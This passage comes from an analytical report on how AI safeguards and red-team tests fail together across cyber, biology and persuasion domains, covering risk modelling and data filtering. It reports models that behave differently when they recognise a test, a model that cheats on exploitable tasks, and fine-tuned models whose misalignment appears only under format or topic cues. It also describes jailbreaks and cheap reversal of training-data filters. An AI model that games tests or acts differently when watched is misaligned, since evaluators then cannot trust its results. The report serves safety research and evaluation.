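The 75% figure describes a weakness in the model itself. Another safeguard may still compensate for that weakness, as a classifier may have done for biology in FAR.AI's tests of Grok 4.5.

### When 300 tests count as 55

If a model passes 300 independent tests without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 1% of similar requests. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives a quick estimate of this limit.

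Red-team tests are often not independent. Testers may apply one jailbreak technique to ten requests, and a technique that fails on the first will probably fail on most of the others. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size. For n tests in groups of m, with a correlation of ρ (rho) between results in the same group, it is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 300 tests in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of tests is 300/5.5, or about 55. The limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 5.5%, which is close to the worst case for that correlation. The beta-binomial model, a common way to describe grouped data, gives a limit of about 3.4%, but a developer would need evidence that failures cluster in that way.

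Reusing the same techniques in more domains may add very little. Suppose the testers try their 30 techniques on ten requests in each of three domains and again see no failures. If a technique's results are as closely correlated between domains as within one, the 900 results are equivalent to only 58 independent ones. The equivalent number rises to 120 if the correlation between domains is 0.1, and to 164 if there is none. The published jailbreak tests don't show which of these figures is most realistic.

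All three figures are limits on the average failure rate, so a model could stay within them and still fail much more often in one domain than in the others.

### Uneven refusals within biology

Refusals can vary so much within one domain that even a biology test may poorly predict how a model responds to other biological requests. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) tested 52 models from ten developers on 398 biological requests that they think a model should refuse when they come from general users. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6% of the requests, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4%.

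Even the model with the best average, Sonnet 4.6, did much worse on one of the 29 themes the requests cover, which Marshall and colleagues leave unnamed for safety. It usually answered 6 of the 12 requests in that theme, but only 8 of the other 386. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 10 of the 12, and 12 of the other 386. Of the 52 models, 36 answered all 12, and none answered fewer than 6.

A team that picked 30 of the 398 requests at random would have a 39% chance of including none from this theme. It would then have about an even chance of seeing no failures from Sonnet 4.6.

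Marshall and colleagues call the theme a blind spot, but they acknowledge that judging where the risk begins is partly subjective, and developers may disagree with them about how dangerous the theme is. They used plain requests without jailbreaks and counted any substantive answer as a failure to refuse, even if it was inaccurate. The benchmark therefore measures what models are willing to answer, not how well they resist attack or how much they would help an attacker.

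Results also changed within weeks. Marshall and colleagues tested four models in May 2026 and again on 2 July, using the same requests and grading. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's fell from 80.2% to 68.0%. Opus 4.8's refusal rate stayed about the same.

In May, none of Gemini's refusals came from a filter at Google's interface, but in July almost all of them did. If that filter covers only biology, the improvement doesn't show how Gemini would respond to cyber requests.

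### Models that recognise a test

If a model can recognise tests, they can all share the same blind spot, whatever their subject. Recent models often show signs of this awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during behavioural audits and linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models.

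Apollo Research, which tests models independently, found test awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. The two companies' figures come from different methods, so they don't show which model is more aware. Transformer reports that Apollo thought Astra's awareness limited the value of Apollo's tests.

Reviewers who read only what a model writes may miss most of its awareness of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports signs of awareness in 7.6% of turns. In about six-sevenths of those turns, the signs appeared only in the model's internal activity. Another 9.4% of turns were unclear.

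A model's awareness that it is being tested doesn't by itself make a result invalid. OpenAI uses the broader term "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside a task's scenario. Astra's system card distinguishes this from oversight gaming, in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that makes the test result less meaningful. Both measures depend on the reasoning Astra writes down, so they would miss cases where it leaves that reasoning unwritten.

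How much test recognition weakens a safety argument depends on which tests the model recognises. If it recognised a random 43% of 300 independent tests and behaved well in all 300, the other 171 would still be informative, and the upper limit on its failure rate would rise only from 1% to about 1.8%. But a blatant request for a weapon may look more like a test than a routine coding task does. If the model recognised nearly every biology test, almost no useful evidence would remain in that domain.

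Anthropic said little about how awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, which is cheema's main complaint. A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large in the closely related Claude Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to an artificial task that told the model it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

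Fable 5.2 rarely cheated on most of peralice's other artificial tasks, but it did cheat on a more ordinary programming task with an exploitable flaw. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Telling a model that it is being tested may also affect it differently from letting it work that out. In misuse tests the effect could be the opposite, because a model that thinks nobody is at risk might help more readily.

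### The same attackers and graders

Testers can also create shared blind spots. For example, attacker models such as OpenAI's GPT-Red wrote Astra's fixed jailbreak prompts for biological, violence and cyber risks, so a trick none of those models had learned would be missing from all three tests.

Shared question sets cause a similar problem. Domingues and colleagues found that a model can score zero on the eight standard questions about emergent misalignment even when its other behaviours have changed.

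If one grader scores every domain, its mistakes can produce false passes in all of them. Marshall and colleagues used three graders, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and took a majority vote. The graders agreed on about 96% of the answers, but some of that agreement could come from shared errors, which earlier studies found to be common among AI graders. A grader can also be worse in one domain than in others, as FAR.AI's was in biology.

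### Misbehaviour that needs a cue

Some fine-tuned models misbehave only when a prompt resembles their training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. They then asked the usual eight questions, first plainly and then with an instruction to write the answer as text inside Python code. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers.

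| Model | Plain questions, up to 90% insecure code | Python format, 20% insecure code | Python format, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The questions covered the same subjects in both versions, and only the format changed. If a developer tested such a model on biology and persuasion in ordinary chat, both tests could miss the problem. Testing every harm domain is therefore not enough if all the tests have the same format.

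The cue that triggers misaligned answers can also be a topic. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned a fishing trip, but never when the user mentioned being bored on a road trip.

Further training removed most of the misalignment. After GPT-4o had learned from insecure code alone, Dubiński and colleagues trained it on 10,000 helpful and harmless answers. Misaligned answers in the Python format fell to 0.41%, and substantial misbehaviour remained on only two of the eight questions.

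They also tested inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable. This suppressed misalignment on plain questions in models trained on insecure code, but harmless instructions, such as one to be truth-seeking, brought some of it back. Anthropic has used inoculation prompting to train its own models. In experiments closer to that training, in which models learned from their own answers or from examples that included reasoning, the returning misalignment was usually weaker but did not disappear.

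Dubiński and colleagues describe their experiments as small-scale and artificial. The standard test produces 800 answers per model from only eight questions, so the effective sample is much smaller. The experiments show that a model can get a clean result and still have this kind of failure, but they don't show how common the failure is in commercial models.

### What a red-team report should disclose

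Readers need to know how tests are grouped to judge how far a result in one domain applies to another. A red-team report should give the number of distinct requests and techniques, and how many results came from each. Marshall and colleagues, for example, ran each of 398 requests ten times. The resulting 3,980 answers per model show how consistently a model treats those requests, but they don't show how it would treat 3,980 different ones.

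Developers sometimes omit even basic counts. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, told Fortune (2026) that Astra's system card didn't give the number of items in one internal hallucination test.

Reports should also disclose which techniques, attacker models, prompt formats and graders the testers used in more than one domain. A table of all attempts, including failures, with a row for each technique and a column for each domain, would let readers calculate how often techniques that work in cyber also work in biology. Developers could replace the names of dangerous techniques with codes, as Marshall and colleagues did for their themes.

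Evaluators should report results separately for each domain and for the main themes within it, and state the test date, the model version and the safeguards that were running. OpenAI's jailbreak results for Astra, for instance, cover the model without its production classifiers, whereas FAR.AI attacked complete systems.

A report should give, for each domain, the share of tests that the model appeared to recognise and its failure rate on the rest. If a model passed every biology test but appeared to recognise nearly all of them, readers would know to give those passes little weight.

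## How should risk estimates account for shared causes?

A developer can account for a shared cause by calculating the failure rate with the cause present and with it absent, then averaging the two according to how likely each situation is. Ignoring the cause can make an estimate too low or too high, depending on whether it is for failure in all harm domains at once or in at least one. Researchers have mostly modelled one domain at a time, so their estimates don't show how likely safeguards in several domains are to fail together.

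### Two layers in three domains

Suppose a developer protects a language model with refusal training and a guard classifier in three domains: cyberattack, biological weapons and persuasion. Suppose also that 5% of new jailbreak techniques exploit a weakness that affects all three domains. These techniques always defeat refusal training and get past the classifier half of the time in each domain. Against every other technique, each layer fails 5% of the time. Apart from the shared weakness, all failures are independent.

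The chance that a new technique defeats both layers in one domain is

(0.05 × 1 × 0.5) + (0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05) = 0.027

or 2.7%. More than nine-tenths of this comes from the first term, which covers the shared weakness.

A developer who tested the layers separately would find that refusal training fails against 9.75% of techniques and the classifier against 7.25%. Multiplying those rates gives an estimate that 0.7% of techniques defeat both layers, about a quarter of the true figure.

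The same approach works for three domains. A technique that exploits the weakness defeats both layers in all three domains with probability 0.5³, and any other technique does so with probability 0.0025³. The chance that all three domains fail is therefore

(0.05 × 0.5³) + (0.95 × 0.0025³) = 0.0063

or 0.63%. The chance that at least one domain fails is 5.1%. The table compares these results with those from other assumptions about the same two layers.

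| Assumption | One given domain fails | At least one fails | All three fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers and domains independent | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.00004% |
| Layers dependent, domains independent | 2.7% | 8.0% | 0.002% |
| Shared weakness | 2.7% | 5.1% | 0.63% |
| Worst case for each column | 7.3% | 21.8% | 7.3% |

A developer who assumed independence everywhere would underestimate the chance of at least one failure, at 2.1%, while one who corrected only for dependence between layers would overestimate it, at 8.0%.

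The last row uses only the failure rates of the separate layers. Its final two figures are worst cases for different outcomes and can't both be true, because the first holds only if the domains never fail together and the second only if they always do.

### Any failure or all failures

Dependence between domains changes how failures are spread across techniques, but not the average number of failures. In the example, 1,000 new techniques cause about 82 domain failures on average, whether or not the domains are independent. With independent domains, about 80 techniques cause those failures, and nearly all of them work in only one domain. With the shared weakness, 51 techniques cause them, and 25 of those work in two or three domains.

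If the damage from a failure in one domain doesn't depend on whether other domains fail, the average damage is the same whether failures across domains are correlated or independent. A developer who needs only that average can ignore dependence between domains, but not dependence between safeguard layers.

The chance of at least one failure matters most when a single failure is enough to trigger the full consequence, as when an alleged cyber jailbreak took Claude Fable 5 offline.

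The chance of several failures happening together matters more when their harms compound. A cyberattack on hospitals would do more damage during a deliberate epidemic, and a propaganda campaign could discourage people from following medical advice. If failures in two domains do four times the damage of one, and failures in three do nine times, the average damage is about 1.8 times as high with the shared weakness as it would be if the domains failed independently.

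Responders face a similar problem. If the weakness is shared, about 25 in 1,000 techniques would overwhelm a team that can deal with only one domain at a time, compared with two if the domains are independent. This assumes that people use the technique in several domains at around the same time, which is more likely if someone publishes it than if one criminal group keeps it secret.

### Real common causes and shared uncertainty

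Estimates for different domains can be correlated even when nothing in the system connects the domains. Suppose failures in the three domains are independent and equally common, but the developer doesn't know whether the rate is 1% or 9% and considers both equally likely.

The average estimate is 5%, and cubing it gives a 0.0125% chance that all three domains fail. This is wrong because the rate is either low everywhere or high everywhere. The developer should average the two cubes instead:

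(0.01³ + 0.09³) / 2 = 0.000365

or about 0.037%, nearly three times as high. The domains appear linked only because the developer is uncertain about the same number in all of them.

More data can remove correlation that comes from uncertainty about a shared failure rate. If tests show that the rate is 1% in cyber, the developer can use 1% for biology too and then treat the failures as independent. If the failures have a real common cause, testing can reveal it, but the developer would have to change the safeguards to remove it. A real common cause also makes failures cluster on the same techniques in test results, whereas an unknown but constant rate doesn't.

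Both can be present at once. In the main example, the classifier misses 50% of the techniques that exploit the shared weakness. If the developer knows only that the miss rate is the same in every domain and equally likely to be 10% or 90%, the average is still 50%, but the chance of all three domains failing rises from 0.63% to 1.8%.

An expert's estimates can also be correlated, because someone who is pessimistic about one step of an attack may be pessimistic about the rest. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) ask experts to estimate each step, then run thousands of simulations that draw on their answers. To account for this correlation, they take all the estimates in each simulation from a single expert.

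Averaging experts' estimates before multiplying them can greatly change the result. Suppose one expert gives each of three steps a 10% chance of success and another gives each step 50%. Multiplying each expert's estimates and then averaging the two results gives a 6.3% chance that all three steps succeed. Averaging the estimates for each step first gives 30% per step, and multiplying those averages gives only 2.7%.

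Keeping the answers together doesn't correct for errors that all the experts share. Murray and colleagues also tested a cheaper method in which a language model played five cybersecurity experts. If one model supplies all five opinions, averaging them can't remove that model's biases.

### Methods for modelling dependence

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods that other industries use to estimate risk. Several of these methods can represent a shared cause, but they require different information.

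A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could produce it. For the cyber domain in the example, the tree would show that the event occurs if either both layers fail for separate reasons, or a technique exploits the shared weakness and the classifier misses it. Engineers call these combinations minimal cut sets, because removing any failure from a set would prevent the event. The tree is easy to check, but it represents a shared cause only if someone has thought to include it.

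A Bayesian network represents events as points and causal links as arrows from cause to effect. The example has one cause, the shared weakness, with arrows to six possible failures, one for each layer in each domain. Analysts can also use the network to update their estimates after observing a failure. If a new technique defeats both layers in cyber, the chance that it exploits the shared weakness rises from 5% to 91%, and the chance that it will also defeat both layers in biology rises from 2.7% to 46%.

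The network also reduces the number of probabilities to measure. Describing every combination of six failures takes 63 probabilities. The example needs only five: how common the weakness is, and how often each layer fails with and without it. This reduction depends on the network's arrows being right, which Touzet and colleagues call a strong assumption that is difficult to validate.

In the example, once a technique exploits the weakness, the classifier fails independently in each domain. If it instead failed in all three domains or in none, the chance that all three fail would be 2.5% instead of 0.63%. Failures could be linked in this way if one monitor design covers several domains.

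A copula combines separate failure rates into a joint distribution without modeling what causes the failures to coincide. It is useful when a developer has seen failures occur together but can't explain why. Different copulas can match the same separate rates and pairwise correlations but give different probabilities that all the safeguards fail together. That probability is the most important estimate, and choosing the wrong copula can badly distort it.

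Worst-case bounds don't require assumptions about how failures are related, but they can be very wide. Sensitivity analysis changes one assumption at a time to show how much the estimate depends on it. In the example, halving both layers' ordinary 5% failure rates only lowers the chance that a given domain fails from 2.7% to 2.6%. Halving the classifier's failure rate against the shared weakness instead lowers that chance to 1.5%, and divides the chance that all three domains fail by eight.

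The second improvement still reduces the risk in each domain more even if only 1% of techniques exploit the weakness. A developer can therefore be fairly confident about which improvement to make without knowing exactly how common the weakness is. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about comparing several risk models, which may give different estimates of the damage but the same answer about which safeguard would reduce it most.

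### What AI risk models include

AI risk modelling is less developed than risk modelling in other safety-critical industries, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) was an early proposal to adapt a method that nuclear and aerospace engineers use to trace possible accidents and estimate how likely and severe they would be.

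Wisakanto and colleagues argue that the usual version relies on dividing a system into parts with known failure rates, which doesn't work well for a neural network. They add that an AI system can fail in ways that nobody put in the diagram. They therefore recommend broad bands of likelihood and severity, such as orders of magnitude, instead of precise probabilities. Shared causes can matter even with bands this broad. In the example, the chance that all three domains fail is about 300 times what it would be if they were independent.

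Touzet and colleagues found that published estimates of AI risk tend to overlook dependence between events, and that published scenarios tend to cover one domain. Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, report that most current risk models treat their parameters as independent. They consider this rarely justified, because an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping malware avoid detection. But a risk model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that could be correlated, and estimating all of those correlations might add more uncertainty than it removes.

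Murray and colleagues allow for some dependence within a scenario. They estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier steps succeeded, so they can multiply these probabilities without treating the steps as independent. If a factor such as an attacker's skill affects several steps, they can add it to a Bayesian network as a common cause. They discuss copulas but left them out of their cyber example to keep it simple.

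They also acknowledge leaving out a dependence between the number of attackers and their success rate, since more people may attempt an attack if it is more likely to succeed. Suppose there is an even chance of 10 attackers who each have a 1% chance of success, or 30 attackers who each have a 3% chance. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.5, but multiplying the average number of attackers by the average success rate gives only 0.4.

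A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the method to cyberattacks. According to Jackson and colleagues, the study relies mainly on two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, to estimate how much AI helps attackers. If performance on those benchmarks poorly predicts success in real attacks, estimates for many steps could be wrong in the same direction.

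For biology, *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (Kim and Potluri, 2025) divides an attack into research, procurement, building and deployment. Its score is meant to resemble the expected number of casualties per incident. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines capability test results with historical cases, expert estimates and comparisons with similar events to estimate the annual risk that a lone terrorist causes an epidemic.

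Each of these cyber and biological models estimates risk in one domain and focuses mainly on what attackers could do with AI, not on whether several safeguards would fail together. A government could add their results to estimate the total expected damage, provided the harms didn't compound. To calculate the chance of a cyber and a biological disaster in the same year, it would also need to estimate how the two are linked.

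### When a bound looks better as failures overlap

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) calculates limits on the safety of AI agents without assuming independence. Its example is a care-home robot with three layers. One checks the robot's plan against its instructions and rules, another checks that its surroundings are suitable, and the third controls its movements.

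The robot is safe only if all three layers work, whereas in defence in depth one working layer is enough. The calculation fits harm domains better, because a developer who wants to prevent every kind of serious misuse needs the safeguards in every domain to work.

Bensalem and colleagues give an example in which the layers fail 5%, 10% and 8% of the time. These rates add up to 23%, so the robot must be safe at least 77% of the time, however the failures are related. They then suppose that each pair of layers fails together 2% of the time. They add those three overlaps to 77% and get 83%, which they present as a better lower bound.

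This is a mistake. The 83% figure is an upper bound, because the calculation overcorrects for occasions when all three layers fail. The paper's exact calculation, in which all three fail 0.4% of the time, gives 82.6%. Adding back only two of the three pairwise overlaps would give a valid lower bound of 81%.

Bensalem and colleagues warn that their bound rises as more failures overlap, so a system can look safer while its true risk increases. However, if the layers' separate failure rates stay the same, more overlap usually makes the robot safer by their definition, because the failures happen on fewer occasions. For example, if each pair of layers fails together 3% of the time instead of 2%, the robot is safe at least 83% of the time, up from 82.6%.

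The warning is correct if the concern is that all the layers will fail at once, or if whatever makes failures overlap also makes each layer fail more often. A flaw in a language model that several layers depend on could do both. Reporting only the chance that at least one layer fails would hide the risk of all of them failing together, and might make an increase in that risk look like an improvement.

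### A procedure for making an estimate

A developer can begin by listing causes that could affect several layers or domains. These might include weights that many refusals depend on, a written policy that omits a dangerous topic, harmless data used to fine-tune both a model and its guard, and a configuration error that turns off monitoring.

No list of causes will be complete, so the estimate should include some chance of a cause that nobody thought of. Risk modellers call this a leak term. Murray and colleagues accept that it is important but set it to zero for simplicity. Even a 0.5% chance that an unknown cause defeats every layer in every domain would raise the chance that all three domains fail in the example from 0.63% to 1.1%.

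The developer then estimates how often each layer fails in each domain when a listed cause is present and when it is absent. Every additional cause doubles the number of combinations, so it is best to focus on the few most important causes. If two causes are rare and unrelated, considering them one at a time is usually accurate enough.

Risk estimates should be ranges, with separate figures for the chance that at least one domain fails and the chance that all of them do. Assuming that safeguard layers fail independently usually gives the optimistic end of the range. Assuming that domains fail independently gives a low estimate of the chance that all fail but a high estimate of the chance that at least one does. Jackson and colleagues add that the right figure depends on how it will be used. A safety threshold calls for a cautious upper estimate, while a lower one may be enough for deciding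 which safeguard to improve first.

Finally, the developer should state which measurements would narrow the range. The table shows the possible values in the example after each additional measurement, assuming the tests are large enough to make random error negligible.

| What the developer has measured | At least one domain fails | All three fail |
|---|---|---|
| Each layer separately | 0–21.8% | 0–7.3% |
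| Both layers together in each domain | 2.7–8.2% | 0–2.7% |
| The same techniques in each pair of domains | 4.5–5.7% | 0–1.3% |
| The same techniques in all three domains | 5.1% | 0.63% |

Testing both layers together removes most of the uncertainty about whether safeguards will fail in any domain. To learn how often they will fail in all three, the developer has to try the same techniques in every domain.

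Real tests are much smaller, and failures in all three domains are rare. A test of 1,000 new techniques would find about six that defeat the safeguards in all three, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.2% to 1.3%. If the developer can recognise techniques that exploit the shared weakness, it would be more efficient to test 100 of those in every domain. About 12 or 13 would succeed in all three. Multiplying that share by the 5% of techniques that exploit the weakness would give a range of roughly 0.3% to 1%, using a tenth as many techniques. But the developer would still need to estimate the 5% separately, and any error in that estimate would change the result proportionally.

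## What makes failures less correlated, and what does it cost?

Failures become less correlated when a developer adds a safeguard that doesn't depend on what the existing ones share. Removing dangerous knowledge from a model can do this, as can controlling the materials or computer systems an attacker needs. Each works in only some harm domains and makes legitimate work harder. The opposite strategy is to repair the mechanism that several domains share. This could protect all of them, but a failed repair would leave them all exposed.

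### Removing knowledge instead of willingness

Refusal training, guard classifiers and probes are all meant to stop a model from outputting dangerous information it has learned. A developer can instead filter that information out of the training data so that the model never learns it. A jailbreak may then stop the model from refusing without giving it the ability to help.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text about potentially dangerous biology. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, or 8.4% of the pre-training documents. A more selective version sent such documents to a small classifier, using less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The filtered models knew much less about the removed subjects,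 and the researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities.

Filtering also withstood harmless fine-tuning, which can weaken both a model's refusals and its guard. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models further on ordinary encyclopedia text, their knowledge of the removed subjects didn't increase. The same training quickly defeated circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful material.

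Circuit breaking did better when the researchers gave the models a passage containing the answer, which the filtered models could use but those with circuit breaking mostly could not. The two methods therefore compensated for each other's weaknesses, but an attack that combined fine-tuning on dangerous text with a supplied passage defeated each method alone and both together.

Filtering training data probably offers little protection against harmful persuasion, because a model can learn to argue and flatter from almost any kind of writing. O'Brien and colleagues note that earlier attempts to filter out toxic text did not reliably produce safer models. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies.

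### The cost to neighbouring science

Filtering whole documents removes harmless science along with the dangerous parts. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead removed individual tokens, the words or word fragments a model reads. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve biology. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens did less damage to biology than filtering documents.

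Filtering also worked better in larger models. After token filtering, a model with 1.8 billion parameters predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Rathi and Radford could still train the token-filtered models to refuse medical questions, so a developer can use filtering and refusal training together.

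These models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Bengio and colleagues warn that filtering very large datasets is expensive and error-prone, and can lower the quality of the remaining data.

### Undoing a biological filter for $80

Filtering is easier to reverse when the missing data is public. Protein language models learn from proteins' amino acid sequences, and developers usually release the models' weights. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) from AISI, Oxford and other institutions trained such models with and without viral proteins in the training data.

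One test measured how well the models' predictions of the effects of mutations on proteins correlated with laboratory results. From the smallest to the largest model, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 in unfiltered models but only 0.071 in filtered ones. For other proteins, the rise was almost the same with or without filtering.

In the largest model, most of the average loss came from a single family of viruses, and some other families showed almost none. A developer who reported only the average could overlook subjects that the filter barely affected.

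Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance. The computing cost was under $80 even for the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters. That figure leaves out the cost of finding the sequences, but most of them are public.

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of reversing O'Brien and colleagues' filter would also be below $100. But suitable text is harder to obtain. O'Brien and colleagues note that they took their attack data from a collection of dangerous-knowledge datasets and tests that cost over $200,000 to make. How long a filter lasts may therefore depend mainly on who can get the missing data, which is why Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to that data or to the models themselves.

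Results for models trained on genomes are also discouraging. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that current filtering may not be very effective and that models can sometimes regain the excluded knowledge quickly. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes a case study in which a non-expert used an AI coding agent to reverse one such filter in a weekend, although GovAI thinks the resulting misuse risk is most likely low.

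These filters hinder medical research. A vaccine researcher who uses a filtered protein model gets the same poor predictions about viruses as an attacker would.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking is harder to separate from ordinary work because it draws on the same skills as programming. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot tried to separate them by removing material about cyberattacks from an open-weight model's training. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the previous model, K3.

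The cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. They also did little to limit what attackers could get from other models, since DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, according to Moonshot.

The effect was probably small partly because the cuts came late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training after pre-training. Leaving out material at that stage can't erase what K3 had already learned. Harmless coding practice may also have taught the model much of what it needed for hacking. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from approved data.

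A deeper cut would probably have cost defenders more too, because they have to find the same flaws in order to fix them.

### Knowledge that only some users receive

A developer could reduce the harm to legitimate users by putting sensitive knowledge in removable parts of a model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) adds a small module for each sensitive subject. Training on virology text always updates the virology module but updates the rest of the network only some of the time. Switching the module off removes much of what the model learned about virology.

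In the main test, one model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. With different modules switched on, it nearly matched five separately filtered models for the cost of training one. A company could give a verified security team the cyber module and leave virology off. If the team jailbroke the model, it would gain little help with virology. But the system that assigns the modules would be a new shared cause of failure, because an attacker who took it over could switch on all of them.

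The removal is also incomplete. Roland and colleagues tested models with subject labels missing from half of the training data, a realistic problem for a huge dataset. With the relevant modules off, the model still predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training. Conventional filtering removed less, leaving a model that matched an ordinary one after 85% of its training. The tests covered models of up to 5 billion parameters, and Roland and colleagues warn that clean separation may be impossible where dangerous and useful abilities overlap heavily.

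### A classifier for each domain

A guard classifier built for one domain can keep working when a jailbreak defeats the model's refusals in every domain. A biology classifier may have done this in FAR.AI's tests of Grok 4.5. Separate classifiers add little independence, though, if the developer builds them all from the same base model or written policy.

Attackers may also have one method that works against many classifiers. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker could use such a technique against each domain's classifier in turn, although each additional classifier would probably require more work and create more chances of detection.

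False alarms can fall mainly on a small group of people. The Anthropic system that Cunningham and colleagues described flagged 0.05% of production traffic, or one exchange in 2,000. If biology made up 1% of that traffic and accounted for every flag, the system would interrupt one biology exchange in 20. To judge this disruption, a developer needs the false-refusal rate among biologists and security researchers as well as the average for all users.

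Safeguards are likely to flag more harmless requests in cyber than in biological weapons, because programmers ask about software flaws every day. Anthropic's fix for the alleged Fable 5 jailbreak flagged more harmless coding requests than before.

### Different methods or different suppliers

Judging by Yang's tests of fixed rules and language-model judges, adding a different kind of safeguard reduces correlation more than adding another company's model does. Rules are cheap to run and easy to inspect, but someone has to write new ones for every area an AI agent works in. A second company's model adds a fee and a delay to each check, and the developer may have to share users' conversations with that company. But it protects against some causes of failure that rules would not address, such as an outage or a faulty update at the first supplier.

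### Layers outside the model

Safeguards outside the model are the least likely to fail because of a jailbreak. Companies that make DNA to order can screen each order against a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. A software patch closes a flaw to every attacker, whichever AI model they used to find it.

Safeguards outside the AI product fail for different reasons than those inside it. A DNA supplier may not screen its orders, or a hospital may take months to install a patch. Neither failure makes a jailbreak more likely, so multiplying the failure rates of an inside and an outside safeguard gives a better estimate of the chance that both fail than it would for two safeguards inside the same product.

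More capable AI could still weaken inner and outer layers together. A biological design tool might produce sequences unlike any on a supplier's list, and a model that finds software flaws faster gives defenders less time to patch them. A developer who judges an outer layer by past incidents could therefore overestimate how well it will work.

Identity checks depend less on the model than refusals do, but someone with a stolen account can pass them without a jailbreak. Jailbreaks can still get past restrictions that work by making the model refuse more, as some of OpenAI's do.

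Each safeguard burdens different people. DNA screening delays some legitimate orders and requires staff to review them. Hospitals and factories have to test patches and sometimes shut down equipment to install them. Identity checks reduce privacy and can exclude students or independent security researchers who have no institution to vouch for them.

Persuasion has no comparable physical or technical barrier. A propagandist needs an audience rather than reagents or a software flaw, so the outer layer is mostly social media companies' efforts to find fake accounts.

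### Repairing the shared mechanism

Instead of adding separate layers, a developer could try to strengthen the weights and refusal signals that several domains share. Orgad and colleagues' pruning experiments suggest this is possible in some open models. The main advantage is that one repair could help across many harms, including persuasion, where filtering and outer layers offer little protection, and harms that nobody thought to build a classifier for.

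A repaired mechanism that all domains depend on would also be easier to monitor. A new failure in cyber, where testing is easy to automate, would be a warning about the other domains. With separate layers, the developer has to test each one.

The same dependence creates a single point of failure. One later update could undo the repair in every domain, and an attacker who learned how to bypass it could use the same method in all of them. A clumsy repair could cause false refusals across many domains, as when pruning made one model refuse most harmless questions about personal finance. Repairing the mechanism behind harmful answers also might not prevent emergent misalignment, which seems to depend largely on other weights.

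### Choosing between the two strategies

The earlier example for risk estimates can show what each strategy gains. In that example, 5% of new jailbreak techniques exploit a weakness shared by cyber, biology and persuasion.

Suppose the developer can make only one of two improvements. The first is a repair that would halve the share of techniques that exploit the weakness, from 5% to 2.5%. The second is a new outer layer in biology that would miss one in five of the attacks that reach it, whatever the technique.

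| Improvement | Biology fails | Cyber fails | At least one domain fails | All three fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 2.7% | 5.1% | 0.63% |
| Repair the shared weakness | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.9% | 0.31% |
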